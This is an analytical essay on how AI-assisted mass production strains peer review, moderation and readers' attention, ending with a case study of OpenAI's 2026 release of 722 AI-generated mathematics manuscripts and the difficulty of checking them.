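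Journals face a similar problem with papers that apply one template to a public health dataset. One such dataset, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of a sample of Americans, and anyone can download the results. An author picks one possible cause, such as a vitamin, and one condition, such as depression, and reports whether they are associated. The author can then produce another paper by changing the vitamin, and a language model can write both the code and the text.

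In a *PLOS Biology* paper, Suchak, Spick and colleagues (2025) reported finding 341 such single-factor studies published over about a decade. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 by 9 October. The search selected papers by study design, so it can't show which authors used AI or which papers came from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship. Some studies also used only certain survey years without a clear reason, which makes it possible to try several periods and report only the one that gave the desired result.

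The main statistical problem is the number of combinations. With 100 possible causes and 50 conditions, there are 5,000 pairs to test. If none were really related, about 250 would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Each could become a paper, and a referee who sees only one of them cannot know about the other 4,999 tests. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for false discoveries to 28 published associations with depression, and only 13 remained significant. The other 15 may include real effects that the data are too weak to confirm. But the correction could account only for published tests, and researchers rarely publish tests that found nothing.

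The Global Burden of Disease study lends itself to a different template. It provides estimates of illness and death by country, age, sex and year, so an author can describe the trend for one disease in one region, then write another paper by changing the disease or the region. These papers may be accurate but still add little, because the estimates are already public. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't make them less redundant.

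A cap on each author would miss most of these papers if they come from many authors who write one or two each. Journals have to set rules by type of study instead. *Science* reported in 2025 that PLOS, Frontiers and other publishers had announced stricter policies for research based on open health datasets. A strict policy could require authors to confirm an association in a second, independent dataset. Only about six of the 250 false associations in the example would be expected to reach significance again in the same direction. Editors would also have fewer papers to send to referees.

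Rules on public-dataset papers are hardest on researchers who can't afford to collect their own data. A second suitable dataset may be expensive or may not exist, so a rule that requires a clear reason for the question and a list of all the tests is easier for them to meet than one that requires new data. But a language model can write a plausible reason, and nobody can easily verify the list.

### What fees and quotas make authors reveal

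Journals could use submission fees instead of rules. Some computer-science venues already charge them. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the cost of submitting determines who submits, and a fee adds to that cost. If acceptance is worth $2,000 to an author and the fee is $100, she submits only if her chance is at least 5%, so paying the fee shows that she has some confidence in the paper. Achim cites Cotton (2013) for the finding that fees and editorial delays both deter authors with poor prospects and save referees' time. He also cites Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) for a model in which well-chosen fees prevent the losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions.

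Submission fees also favor researchers with more money. Suppose paying $100 is as hard for one researcher as paying $500 is for her colleague. If the colleague needs a 5% chance of acceptance to justify a $100 fee, she needs a 25% chance. She would then hold back a paper with a 20% chance, while her colleague would submit one with a 6% chance. Waivers reduce the problem, but an editor has to decide who qualifies, and people who mass-produce papers may apply too.

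arXiv would learn less from an author's willingness to pay a submission fee than a selective journal would, because an author who expects her paper to pass moderation would just pay it. arXiv could refund the fee when a paper passes, which would put most of the cost on authors who submit unacceptable work, but poor researchers would still need the money in advance.

A quota makes an author choose which of her papers to submit, without charging her a fee. Suppose she has written six papers and can submit only two. If she judges them perfectly, the two she picks will on average be 0.95 standard deviations better than her usual work. If her errors of judgement are as large as the differences between her papers, the gain falls to about 0.67. Referees learn which papers she thinks are best without having to read the other four.

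But under a quota, a paper competes only with others by the same author. Suppose a strong author and a weak author each write six papers, with the same spread in quality. The strong author's papers average one standard deviation above the field, and the weak author's average one below. The weak author's best two papers are then about average for the field, and the quota allows them. It excludes the strong author's third-best paper, which is 1.2 standard deviations above average.

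Readers also learn nothing from a quota about authors who never reach it. arXiv's monthly quota makes even some prolific authors delay papers rather than choose among them. Someone who writes 18 papers a year in bursts can eventually post them all. An annual quota of ten would force her to choose, though she could submit all ten in the same week. Moderators need a steady flow of submissions, so a monthly quota suits them better. An annual quota is more useful to referees, who benefit more when authors leave out their weaker papers. arXiv counts rejected papers toward its quota, which gives authors some reason to hold back work that might be rejected.

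Some philosophy journals limit submissions by accepting them only in certain parts of the year. This may discourage people from submitting on impulse, but it favours authors who can wait over those who need a publication before applying for a job.

### Rejecting papers at random

Tang and colleagues analyse a lottery in which a journal rejects some papers before anyone reads them. They present it as a thought experiment rather than a policy, though research funders have tried using lotteries to choose among shortlisted proposals.

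Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions and publishes the 100 that referees score highest. If a lottery rejects 10% of submissions before review, the editor still accepts 100 of the remaining 900. She loses about ten papers that she would have accepted and replaces them with the next highest-scoring ones, which are slightly worse on average. But referees have a tenth less to read and may judge the remaining papers more accurately. The lottery improves what the journal publishes if the gain from more accurate judgments is larger than the loss from the weaker replacements.

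In the model, a lottery that rejects a fraction *L* of papers changes referee noise from *σ* to

*σ* × (1 − *L*)^*β*

where *β* measures how strongly noise depends on the load. The table works out the 10% lottery for normally distributed quality and errors, a slightly simpler version than the one Tang and colleagues use. At noise 1, referees' errors vary as much as the quality of the papers does, and at noise 2 they vary twice as much. The figures are changes in how far the average accepted paper exceeds the average submission.

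| Effect of the lighter load on noise | Starting at noise 1 | Starting at noise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (*β* = 0) | −2.9% | −2.9% |
| Noise falls by 5% (*β* = 0.5) | −0.4% | +1.3% |
| Noise falls by 57% (*β* = 8) | +26% | +65% |

The middle row is a natural starting point because *β* is 0.5 if referees spend the same total hours on fewer papers and their errors average out as in repeated measurements. In that case, the lottery is slightly harmful when reviews are fairly accurate and slightly helpful when they are poor. The gains are large only with the extremely strong effect that Tang and colleagues assume, shown in the last row.

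A lottery works better if only weak papers enter it. These papers take up referees' time but have little chance of acceptance, so the journal loses almost nothing when the lottery removes some of them. In the model, the best rule is to enter every paper below some level of quality and exempt the rest. Since the journal can't see quality in advance, it would have to ask authors to volunteer their weak papers.

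A selfish author would refuse to enter, because entering can only reduce her chance of publication. Tang and colleagues therefore assume that authors also care about the quality of the literature they read. Volunteering achieves almost none of the possible improvement when authors give 90% of the weight to their own publications and 10% to the literature, but more than 80% of it when the weights are reversed.

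Authors are also least likely to volunteer at the conferences with the most papers to review, because each entry reduces referee noise less there. Tang and colleagues simulated 100 submissions. At that size, an author who enters a 10% lottery reduces the expected load by 0.1% and, with *β* at 8, referee noise by about 0.8%. At a conference with 25,000 submissions, her entry reduces noise by about 0.003%, so she would give up some of her chance of publication for an improvement that nobody could notice.

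Even a compulsory lottery can't help if referees spend the time they save on something else, or if they disagree because they value different things rather than because they are rushed. It also does little for refereeing as a whole if authors send the randomly rejected papers to another journal. arXiv would gain even less from a lottery because it has no fixed number of places to fill. A lottery would save its moderators some work but discard good papers without improving the choice among the rest.

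Easier writing weakens the lottery further, because authors can respond by submitting more papers. If the lottery rejects 10% of papers at random, someone who wants an average of ten to survive needs to submit about eleven, and a language model makes the extra one easy to produce. A doctoral student with a single paper can't protect herself this way, and an unlucky draw could delay her by months.

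## Where readers' attention goes when a field publishes more

Moderators and referees can save time by turning papers away, but readers have to choose from everything that gets through. When a field publishes more than readers can keep up with, they could read a little of everything, or read the well-known papers and ignore most of the rest.

### How much researchers read

Carol Tenopir and Donald King surveyed American academics about their reading at intervals from 1977 to 2012. Respondents estimated how many articles they had read in the past month, counting only those they had read beyond the abstract, and how long they had spent on the last one. The averages below, for scientists and social scientists, come from *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015). Yearly hours are the number of articles read per year multiplied by the average time per article.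 Tenopir and King calculated the 1977 and 2005 figures in an earlier article, and the same calculation gives the 2012 figure.

| Survey | Articles read per year | Minutes per article | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 150 | 48 | 120 |
| 2005 | 281 | 31 | 144 |
| 2012 | 264 | 31 | 136 |

Surveyed academics read 87% more articles in 2005 than in 1977 but spent only 20% more time reading them. At its long-run growth rate of about 4% a year, the literature tripled over the same period. If these academics were typical, the number of researchers would have had to grow by 60% to keep the number of readings per paper constant, and by 150% to keep reading hours per paper constant. The surveys did not measure the number of researchers, so they can't show on their own whether reading per paper fell. They do show that individual researchers' reading time grew much less than the literature.

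These estimates of how much academics read are rough. In 2012, fewer than 8% of the academics at five universities responded to the survey, and only one of those universities had also taken part in 2005. Few people can say how many articles they read last month, and the surveys multiplied that guess by twelve to get a yearly figure. A few very heavy readers also raise the average. Across all subjects in 2012, the mean was about 21 articles a month and the median was 15, so the typical academic read closer to 180 articles a year than 250.

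These weaknesses misled *Nature*, which reported in 2014 that scientists were reading fewer papers for the first time in 35 years. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Scientists Reading Less?* (2014), the publishing consultant Phil Davis says he asked Tenopir about the statistics, and she reanalysed the data and found no significant difference between 2005 and 2012. *Nature* then changed its story to say that reading might have reached a peak, but Davis thought that claim was no better supported. The two surveys are compatible with a plateau, a small fall or a continued slow rise.

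What researchers mean by "reading" a journal may also have changed. One commenter on Davis's post described interviews by HighWire, a company that hosts journals online. Researchers said they regularly read two or three journals in 2002 and eight to ten in 2012. HighWire found that by 2012 many meant they read the emailed table of contents.

Researchers spread their reading across more journals. According to Tenopir and King, the average university scientist read at least one article from each of 13 journals in 1977 and 33 in 2005. The number of articles found by browsing barely changed, from 88 a year to 95, while the number found by searching rose from 17 to 78. *Reading practices in scholarly work* (Late, Tenopir and colleagues, 2019) doesn't extend this American series, because it surveyed 528 academics in Finland and asked about everything they read, including books and blogs.

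### Citations in large fields

Citations show which papers authors chose to mention, but not which ones they read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 across the 241 subjects in Web of Science. They measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

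They expected attention in large fields to concentrate on famous papers, for two reasons. Overloaded readers and referees understand a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors learn to present their work that way and cite the famous papers again. New papers also compete with each other for attention. In a small field, a good paper can spread as one group mentions it and others follow up the reference, but when hundreds of papers arrive at once, readers may move on from each one before many people have heard of it.

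Chu and Evans measured concentration as the share of a year's citations that went to the most-cited papers. In electrical and electronic engineering, that share rose as the field grew.

| Papers published in the year | Share to top 0.1% | Share to top 1% | Share to bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

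One study measured turnover by ranking the 50 most-cited papers in each subject and comparing the ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that published 100,000. In the largest fields, the top 1% of papers received about as many citations each year as the year before. Papers just below them lost about 17% a year, and those at the top 5% mark or below lost about a quarter. If those rates continued for five years, a paper just outside the top 1% would keep 39% of its yearly citations, and one losing a quarter a year would keep 24%.

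A new paper was less likely to ever reach the top 0.1% when more papers came out in the same year. For the few papers published in 1980 that succeeded, the predicted median time to get there was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers and less than one year in a field with 100,000. A paper that takes nine years to become a standard reference has had many users who could have found a mistake along the way, but one that becomes famous within months has probably been read in depth by few people outside its authors' circle.

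Chu and Evans also measured disruption, which is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the work it built on. The share of papers with a positive score was 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. The share scoring in the top 5% of all papers was 8.8%, 3.6% and 0.6% in fields of those sizes. These last shares work out to 88, 360 and 600 highly disruptive papers a year, so the largest fields still produced the most.

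Some of the pattern may be arithmetic. In a small field, most papers cited in a given year may receive only one or two citations, which leaves little room for inequality. Chance also changes rankings more when citation counts are small. A paper with an expected 20 citations a year will often get 15 or 25, while one with an expected 2,000 will usually stay within about 5% of that. The top 50 would therefore change less in a large field even if its researchers were just as open to new work.

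### Field size and the passage of time

Chu and Evans suspect that a field's growth helps keep the same papers famous, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. Most fields also grow as they get older. A young field may try many approaches before it settles on a few that work, and its established ideas may then attract more researchers. In that case, the stable set of famous papers would help cause the growth.

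*Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* tries to separate the effect of a field's size from that of the calendar year. When each subject is compared with itself over time, allowing for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between successive top-50 lists by only 0.09, about as much as the passage of 15 years. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so the adjustments remove well over half of the apparent effect of size. The remaining effect is statistically clear, and size and year don't always rise together. In biochemistry and molecular biology, the correlation between them is only 0.32.

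Chu and Evans also followed individual authors to check whether a new generation with different habits explained the change. In electrical engineering, when the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a top 1% paper and about two points less likely to go to one in the bottom half. This effect is small for a tenfold change, but it suggests that experienced researchers also rely more on famous papers when there is more to read.

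### Whether papers are forgotten faster

If more papers compete for the same readers, each might also hold their attention for a shorter time. Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Attention decay in science*, found this pattern in citations to papers in physics, chemistry, clinical medicine and molecular biology. They used English-language papers in Web of Science up to 2010, mainly the most-cited tenth, and divided each paper's yearly citations by the number in its peak year. Citations usually peaked two to seven years after publication and then fell, and the fall became steeper over the decades. The time from the peak to the last year in which a paper got at least half of its peak citations became steadily shorter.

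The trend mostly disappeared when Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues measured time in papers published instead of years. For example, a half-life of ten years in a field that publishes 10,000 papers a year spans 100,000 papers, as does a half-life of five years in a field that publishes 20,000 a year. They conclude that a paper loses attention because newer work replaces it, and that each new paper contributes about as much to this loss as new papers did in the past.

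By contrast, Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, found that half-lives became longer in all the disciplines they studied. They used 16 datasets of papers published from 1980 onwards, on subjects from cryptography to criminology. They tracked each paper's share of its discipline's citations for ten years after publication, and left out papers with fewer than ten citations in total.

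Dividing a paper's citations by the discipline's total can reverse a trend. For example, a newer paper might lose citations faster than an older one after each has peaked, but lose its share of the discipline's citations more slowly.

| | Older paper | Newer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the paper's citations | 10% | 12% |
| Yearly growth in all citations in the field | 10% | 3% |
| Half-life of its citation count | 6.6 years | 5.4 years |
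| Yearly fall in its share of the field's citations | 18% | 15% |
| Half-life of its share | 3.5 years | 4.4 years |

The newer paper fades faster when measured by citation count but more slowly when measured by its share of citations, because fewer new citations are diluting that share. The two measures disagree in this way only if the field's growth has slowed. Houssard and colleagues fitted steady exponential growth to the number of papers, so slowing growth is a less likely explanation for the real disagreement, although citations may not have grown at the same rate as papers.

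The length of time each team followed a paper seems more important. Suppose one paper peaked in 1980 and another in 2000, and each falls below half of its peak in the third year and recovers briefly to 55% in the fifteenth. If the data stop in 2010, the older paper's half-life is fifteen years because the recovery counts, while the newer paper's is two years because its recovery hasn't happened yet. A team that followed both for only ten years would get two years for each.

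The evidence that papers are forgotten faster is weak. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues describe no correction for recent papers having fewer years of citation data. When they redefined the half-life as the first year in which a paper's citations fell to half of the peak or less, which a late recovery can't change, the half-life measured in years stopped shrinking. They also found a steeper fall in citations by fitting a curve to each paper. That result doesn't depend on the definition of half-life, but recent papers had fewer years of data there too. The fixed window that Houssard and colleagues used compares decades more fairly, though it can't detect attention that returns after ten years.

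The two large studies of concentration agree much better. Houssard and colleagues also found that citations became more unequal and that the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year. A shrinking fraction of the literature received 80% of each year's citations, and the average age of those papers rose by almost five years. Yet the proportion of papers with no citations in their first two years fell in every discipline. Longer reference lists would help explain how both could happen. If the number of papers doubles and each lists twice as many references, the number of citations quadruples, which is enough for many obscure papers to get one and for famous papers to get far more.

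Houssard and colleagues then built a simulation to test whether growth alone could produce the concentration. Each new paper in the simulation cites ten others. Each citation has an 80% chance of going to a paper that already has citations, with the most-cited papers most likely to be chosen, and a 20% chance of going to an uncited paper. Papers still uncited after two years can no longer be chosen. When the number of new papers grew faster, citations became more unequal and the top papers more stable, because a new paper that got one citation had little chance of catching up. The simulation's rules already favor highly cited papers, so it shows only that growth can strengthen that advantage. Houssard and colleagues say they have not measured how much of the real trend is due to growth.

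### What citations can and cannot show

Citation data are good evidence of how authors divide their citations among papers. They can't show whether total reading has gone up or down, because shares of citations add up to 100% however much anyone reads. They also miss most reading, since academics in the 2012 survey had cited or planned to cite only 43% of the articles they read. About 55% of readings were of articles less than two years old, so new work gets more attention than the ageing list of most-cited papers suggests.

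Researchers may also cite a paper without reading it. The most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Thousands of authors cite it each year because they used the method, and few need to open the paper. These citations still reflect a kind of scrutiny, since laboratories would notice if the method didn't work, but citation data don't distinguish them from passing mentions in an introduction.

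For most papers, concentration probably means fewer readers in a position to catch an error, though a single careful one may be enough.

### AI search and summaries

Researchers increasingly find and read papers with the help of AI. According to Elsevier's *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, 58% of researchers have used AI tools for work, up from 37% a year earlier, and 61% use AI to find and summarise new studies. The 58% and 61% can't both be shares of all respondents. If the 61% is a share of AI users, about 35% of researchers use AI this way. Elsevier, which sells such AI tools, based the report on *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025).

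Springer Nature's *AI for content discovery and submission decisions* (2025) reports a lower figure, with 23% of respondents saying they used AI tools to find content, nearly all of them alongside other methods. The survey had 3,825 respondents, according to the Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute library's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature*. The figures probably differ mainly because Springer Nature asked about finding papers, while the other survey asked about finding and summarising them.

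When a language model suggests references itself, it tends to choose highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models. Among the references that existed, the median had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in the four fields tested had between 50 and 100. Between 77% and 92% of these references were free to read, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature. The two models that invented the most references leaned least towards highly cited work, so a model that invents fewer may do so partly by keeping to papers that appear often in its training data.

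Earlier tests also found that language models favour highly cited work, but results differed on whether they favour newer or older papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models favoured recent papers. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes a test by Petiska in which ChatGPT favoured older papers when writing reviews of environmental science.

Fame can't be the whole explanation. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports an experiment in which each prompt showed a model 30 papers, without indicating which were famous, and let it cite at most ten. Every model cited some papers far more often than chance would predict and never cited some others, even though they appeared in about thirteen prompts. A model that picked ten papers at random each time would pass over a given paper all thirteen times only about once in 200. Experts who completed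 53 of the same prompts showed no comparable pattern.

Studies of people who use AI suggest the opposite. Kusumegi and colleagues found that Bing's users reached less-cited papers after it added a chatbot, and that researchers who adopted language models cited newer and less-cited work, though one of the changes in citations was not statistically significant on SSRN. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that papers written with a model's help cite more references on a wider range of topics, but warns that a more varied bibliography may only contain more references with little relevance to the argument.

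These results are partly compatible. A search tool can retrieve obscure papers that a model would not recall on its own, and a researcher can reject its suggestions. Individual reading lists can also get longer while a field as a whole reads less widely. Suppose ten researchers each cite ten papers with no overlap, for a total of 100. With an AI tool, each cites fifteen papers, ten that everyone cites and five that no one else does. Each researcher now cites 50% more papers, but together they cite only 60. Studies that compare individual bibliographies would count this as wider reading. No study here measures the combined effect on a whole field.

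AI tools can also leave out papers for reasons unrelated to their quality. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani and Schultz (2026) asked five tools to find 102 articles that people had already collected on a European weather pattern called the Spanish plume. They advise researchers to check whether older articles or whole publishers are missing from the results, and to search with subscription access, because some tools can't get past paywalls. The tools that were also asked to write a synthesis did not do it well. The test covered only one weather pattern, but the results could be checked against a known list.

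Even a tool that found every relevant paper could reduce scrutiny if researchers read its summaries instead of the papers. Many are short of time, and only 45% of researchers in Elsevier's survey said they had enough time for research (Research Information, *Only 45 per cent of researchers have sufficient time for research*). A summary of the mouse study described earlier would report that the drug lowers blood pressure, but it would probably leave out the table of readings in which an attentive reader might notice something wrong. Under Tenopir and King's definition, reading only the summary would not count as reading the article.

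## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An unreleased AI model had produced them. Research output in most fields grows by a few per cent a year, which gives readers time to adjust.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems as part of an evaluation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds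 more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

Some manuscripts concern famous problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. Another manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all have real part 1/2. The manuscript claims only that none of them has a real part above 7/8.

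The 722 manuscripts equal only about half a day of submissions to arXiv, which received about 1,350 a day in September across all subjects. But mathematicians who post proofs there have normally checked them first. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a norm in the field that authors understand their argument, have verified it and take full responsibility for it. Someone who prompts a model may do none of this, so the manuscript can reach its first outside reader without the author's usual check.

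### What the advisory group asked for

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

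The group published its recommendations a week before the release, after more than 600 mathematicians had replied to its survey. It asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If companies had significant results anyway, it wanted them released as soon as possible, under several conditions. The table compares the main conditions with what OpenAI did. It also draws on Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* and, for the share of formal proofs, Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

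| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and record every change | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, keeps earlier versions public and is exploring alternatives hosted by the community |
| Give the model's name, prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | OpenAI gave an average computing time and summaries of the reasoning for 10 families, but no model name or prompts |
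| Credit earlier ideas and write each proof in the usual style | OpenAI promises better citations and explanations in future releases |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible, and state the status of each | About 42% of the main results had formal proofs by mid-October |
| Explain how the company chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | OpenAI gave the approximate number of problems it posed |
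| Fund work to understand the results, through existing non-profit institutions | OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences |

OpenAI followed several of the recommendations in part, though Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes in his blog post *Slopocalypse* that the company completely ignored them. Woit also complains that AGMAI left it to mathematicians in general to judge how well OpenAI had complied. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group made clear its involvement was not an endorsement of the results.

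The missing details about failures would help a reader decide how far to trust a proof that nobody has checked. Suppose the model wrote a plausible proof for all 4,000 problems, 350 of the proofs were right, and OpenAI's screening kept 95% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. OpenAI would then publish about 333 right proofs and 73 wrong ones, so 18% of the published proofs would be wrong. If the screening kept only 0.5% of the wrong proofs, 5% of the published proofs would be wrong. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model could not solve. It also reports that several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the very specialised questions.

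### The sign error

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after posting them. One contained a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, reports that the error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Each withdrawn manuscript now carries a notice explaining the gap. OpenAI also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions.

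Accounts differ on who found the error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the error in its own audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Both accounts could be true if a reader's message prompted the audit. If the audit alone found the error, OpenAI could have caught it by waiting a day before publishing, but the case for publishing is stronger if outside readers found what the company had missed.

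The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is the rate of problems serious enough to need a change only if people had closely examined all 722 by then. If they had examined only 100, the rate among those would be 17%. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expects people to find more errors. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

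The withdrawals also show how quickly a mistake can spread when one manuscript relies on another. In June, Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warned in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* that mathematicians might build new results on faulty AI-written ones. In this case the model itself built on a faulty proof before anyone outside the company could read it. A referee with limited time would do best to start with the manuscripts that others depend on.

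### What a formal proof establishes

Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. To formalise a theorem, a person or a model writes its definitions, statement and proof in Lean's language. A small program at the core of Lean then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms and theorems Lean has already verified. It checks a routine calculation on page 90, which a human referee might skim, as strictly as the first line.

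In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a formal proof for every result, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The October release was much larger, but a smaller share of its results had formal proofs. If each family has one main result, 42% is about 156 families with formal proofs, which leaves 216 where people have to find any mistakes.

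Even for the other 156, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's result. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every prime number divisible by 6 is a perfect square, because no such prime exists. A theorem whose conditions contradict each other also covers no cases, and the contradiction can be hard to spot among a dozen technical conditions. A formula can also be true in Lean but meaningless to a mathematician, because Lean's main mathematical library defines division by zero as zero.

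OpenAI's most famous proof has a similar mismatch. On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and published a Lean proof with it. Four weeks later a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but Lean has not checked the paper people would read to understand it. Mathematicians were studying this proof intensively and still needed four weeks to publish the discrepancy, so a similar one in an obscure family could go unnoticed for much longer.

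A formal proof can also assume other results without proving them. AGMAI accepts this when a full formalisation would take too long, provided the community accepts the assumed results and the company discloses them. It also wants companies to supply a separate file with the theorem's statement, so that software can confirm that the proof establishes that statement and not a slightly different one.

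Lean can't check whether a theorem is new or whether the idea behind it came from another paper. Every result in the August release had a formal proof, but Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints about the release's academic rigour.

A formal proof also doesn't mean that anyone understands the argument. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly because the method may solve other problems. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University had a similar reaction to some of the papers, though Hector Pasten of the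 Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw did better at citing other authors.

### How long refereeing would take

Nobody has tried to referee the whole release, but the table roughly estimates how long it would take. It assumes one referee per manuscript, with more time for each of the 372 main manuscripts than for each of the 350 others, which share some ideas with the main ones. A full-time year is 1,800 hours. The last column compares the total refereeing time with about 2,170 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or three hours per manuscript.

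| Hours per main manuscript | Hours per other manuscript | Total hours | Full-time years | Referee hours per computing hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4,420 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 18,380 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 160 | 40 | 73,520 | 41 | 34 |

The first row allows time to follow the main idea and test the steps that look doubtful. The middle row allows a working week for each main result, which is a more reasonable guess for an unfamiliar proof that turns out to be correct. Proofs of famous conjectures could take much longer than even the last row allows, and a second referee would double every total.

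The comparison with computing time depends on what OpenAI counts as a result. If the three hours cover a whole family, the ratios roughly double. But the model also worked on problems it did not solve. At three hours each, all 4,000 problems would take 12,000 hours, and the middle estimate would fall to 1.5 hours of refereeing per hour of computing. The bigger difference is that OpenAI can run thousands of copies of a model at once. With enough computers, the model could work through all 4,000 problems in an afternoon, while a hundred mathematicians who each gave two hours a week would need 92 weeks to referee the results.

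Formal proofs reduce this work. If a referee needs five hours to check the formal statement of a main result instead of 40 to check its proof, formal proofs for 156 families cut the middle estimate by 30%, to 12,920 hours. Formal proofs for all 372 would cut it by 71%. These savings apply only to checking correctness, because someone who wants to understand a proof still has to read it.

Even 18,380 hours is less than 0.02% of the time that researchers spent on refereeing in 2020. But only a few specialists can judge each manuscript, and they have to find the ones in their area first. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts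 connected with his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

Buzzard's way of choosing is sensible, and it means attention will be very uneven. A claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture will probably attract dozens of expert readers, while a minor result in a neglected area may get none.

### Publishing everything at once

Many mathematicians objected more to how OpenAI published the results than to the results themselves. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Woit accuses OpenAI of exploiting how mathematicians earn credit. Mathematicians get credit mainly for solving open problems, although solutions matter mostly for the understanding that comes with them. A company that releases hundreds of solutions gets the credit immediately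 and leaves others to work out what the proofs mean.

The release also leaves mathematicians with most of the checking. A doctoral student whose thesis problem is on the list has to decide whether to continue without knowing if the proof is correct. She needs a new topic if it is, but if she switches and the proof turns out to be wrong, she may have given up a good topic for nothing. To find out, she may have to spend weeks refereeing a badly written manuscript.

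But OpenAI's secrecy had caused her much the same trouble. In September the company said that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but didn't say which. She could not have known whether hers was among them, and had no proof to examine. Publication at least lets her see the claimed result and look for the mistake. It also reaches specialists whom OpenAI would not have known to ask, and lets anyone see which three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew and why, whereas journals usually don't disclose the errors that referees find.

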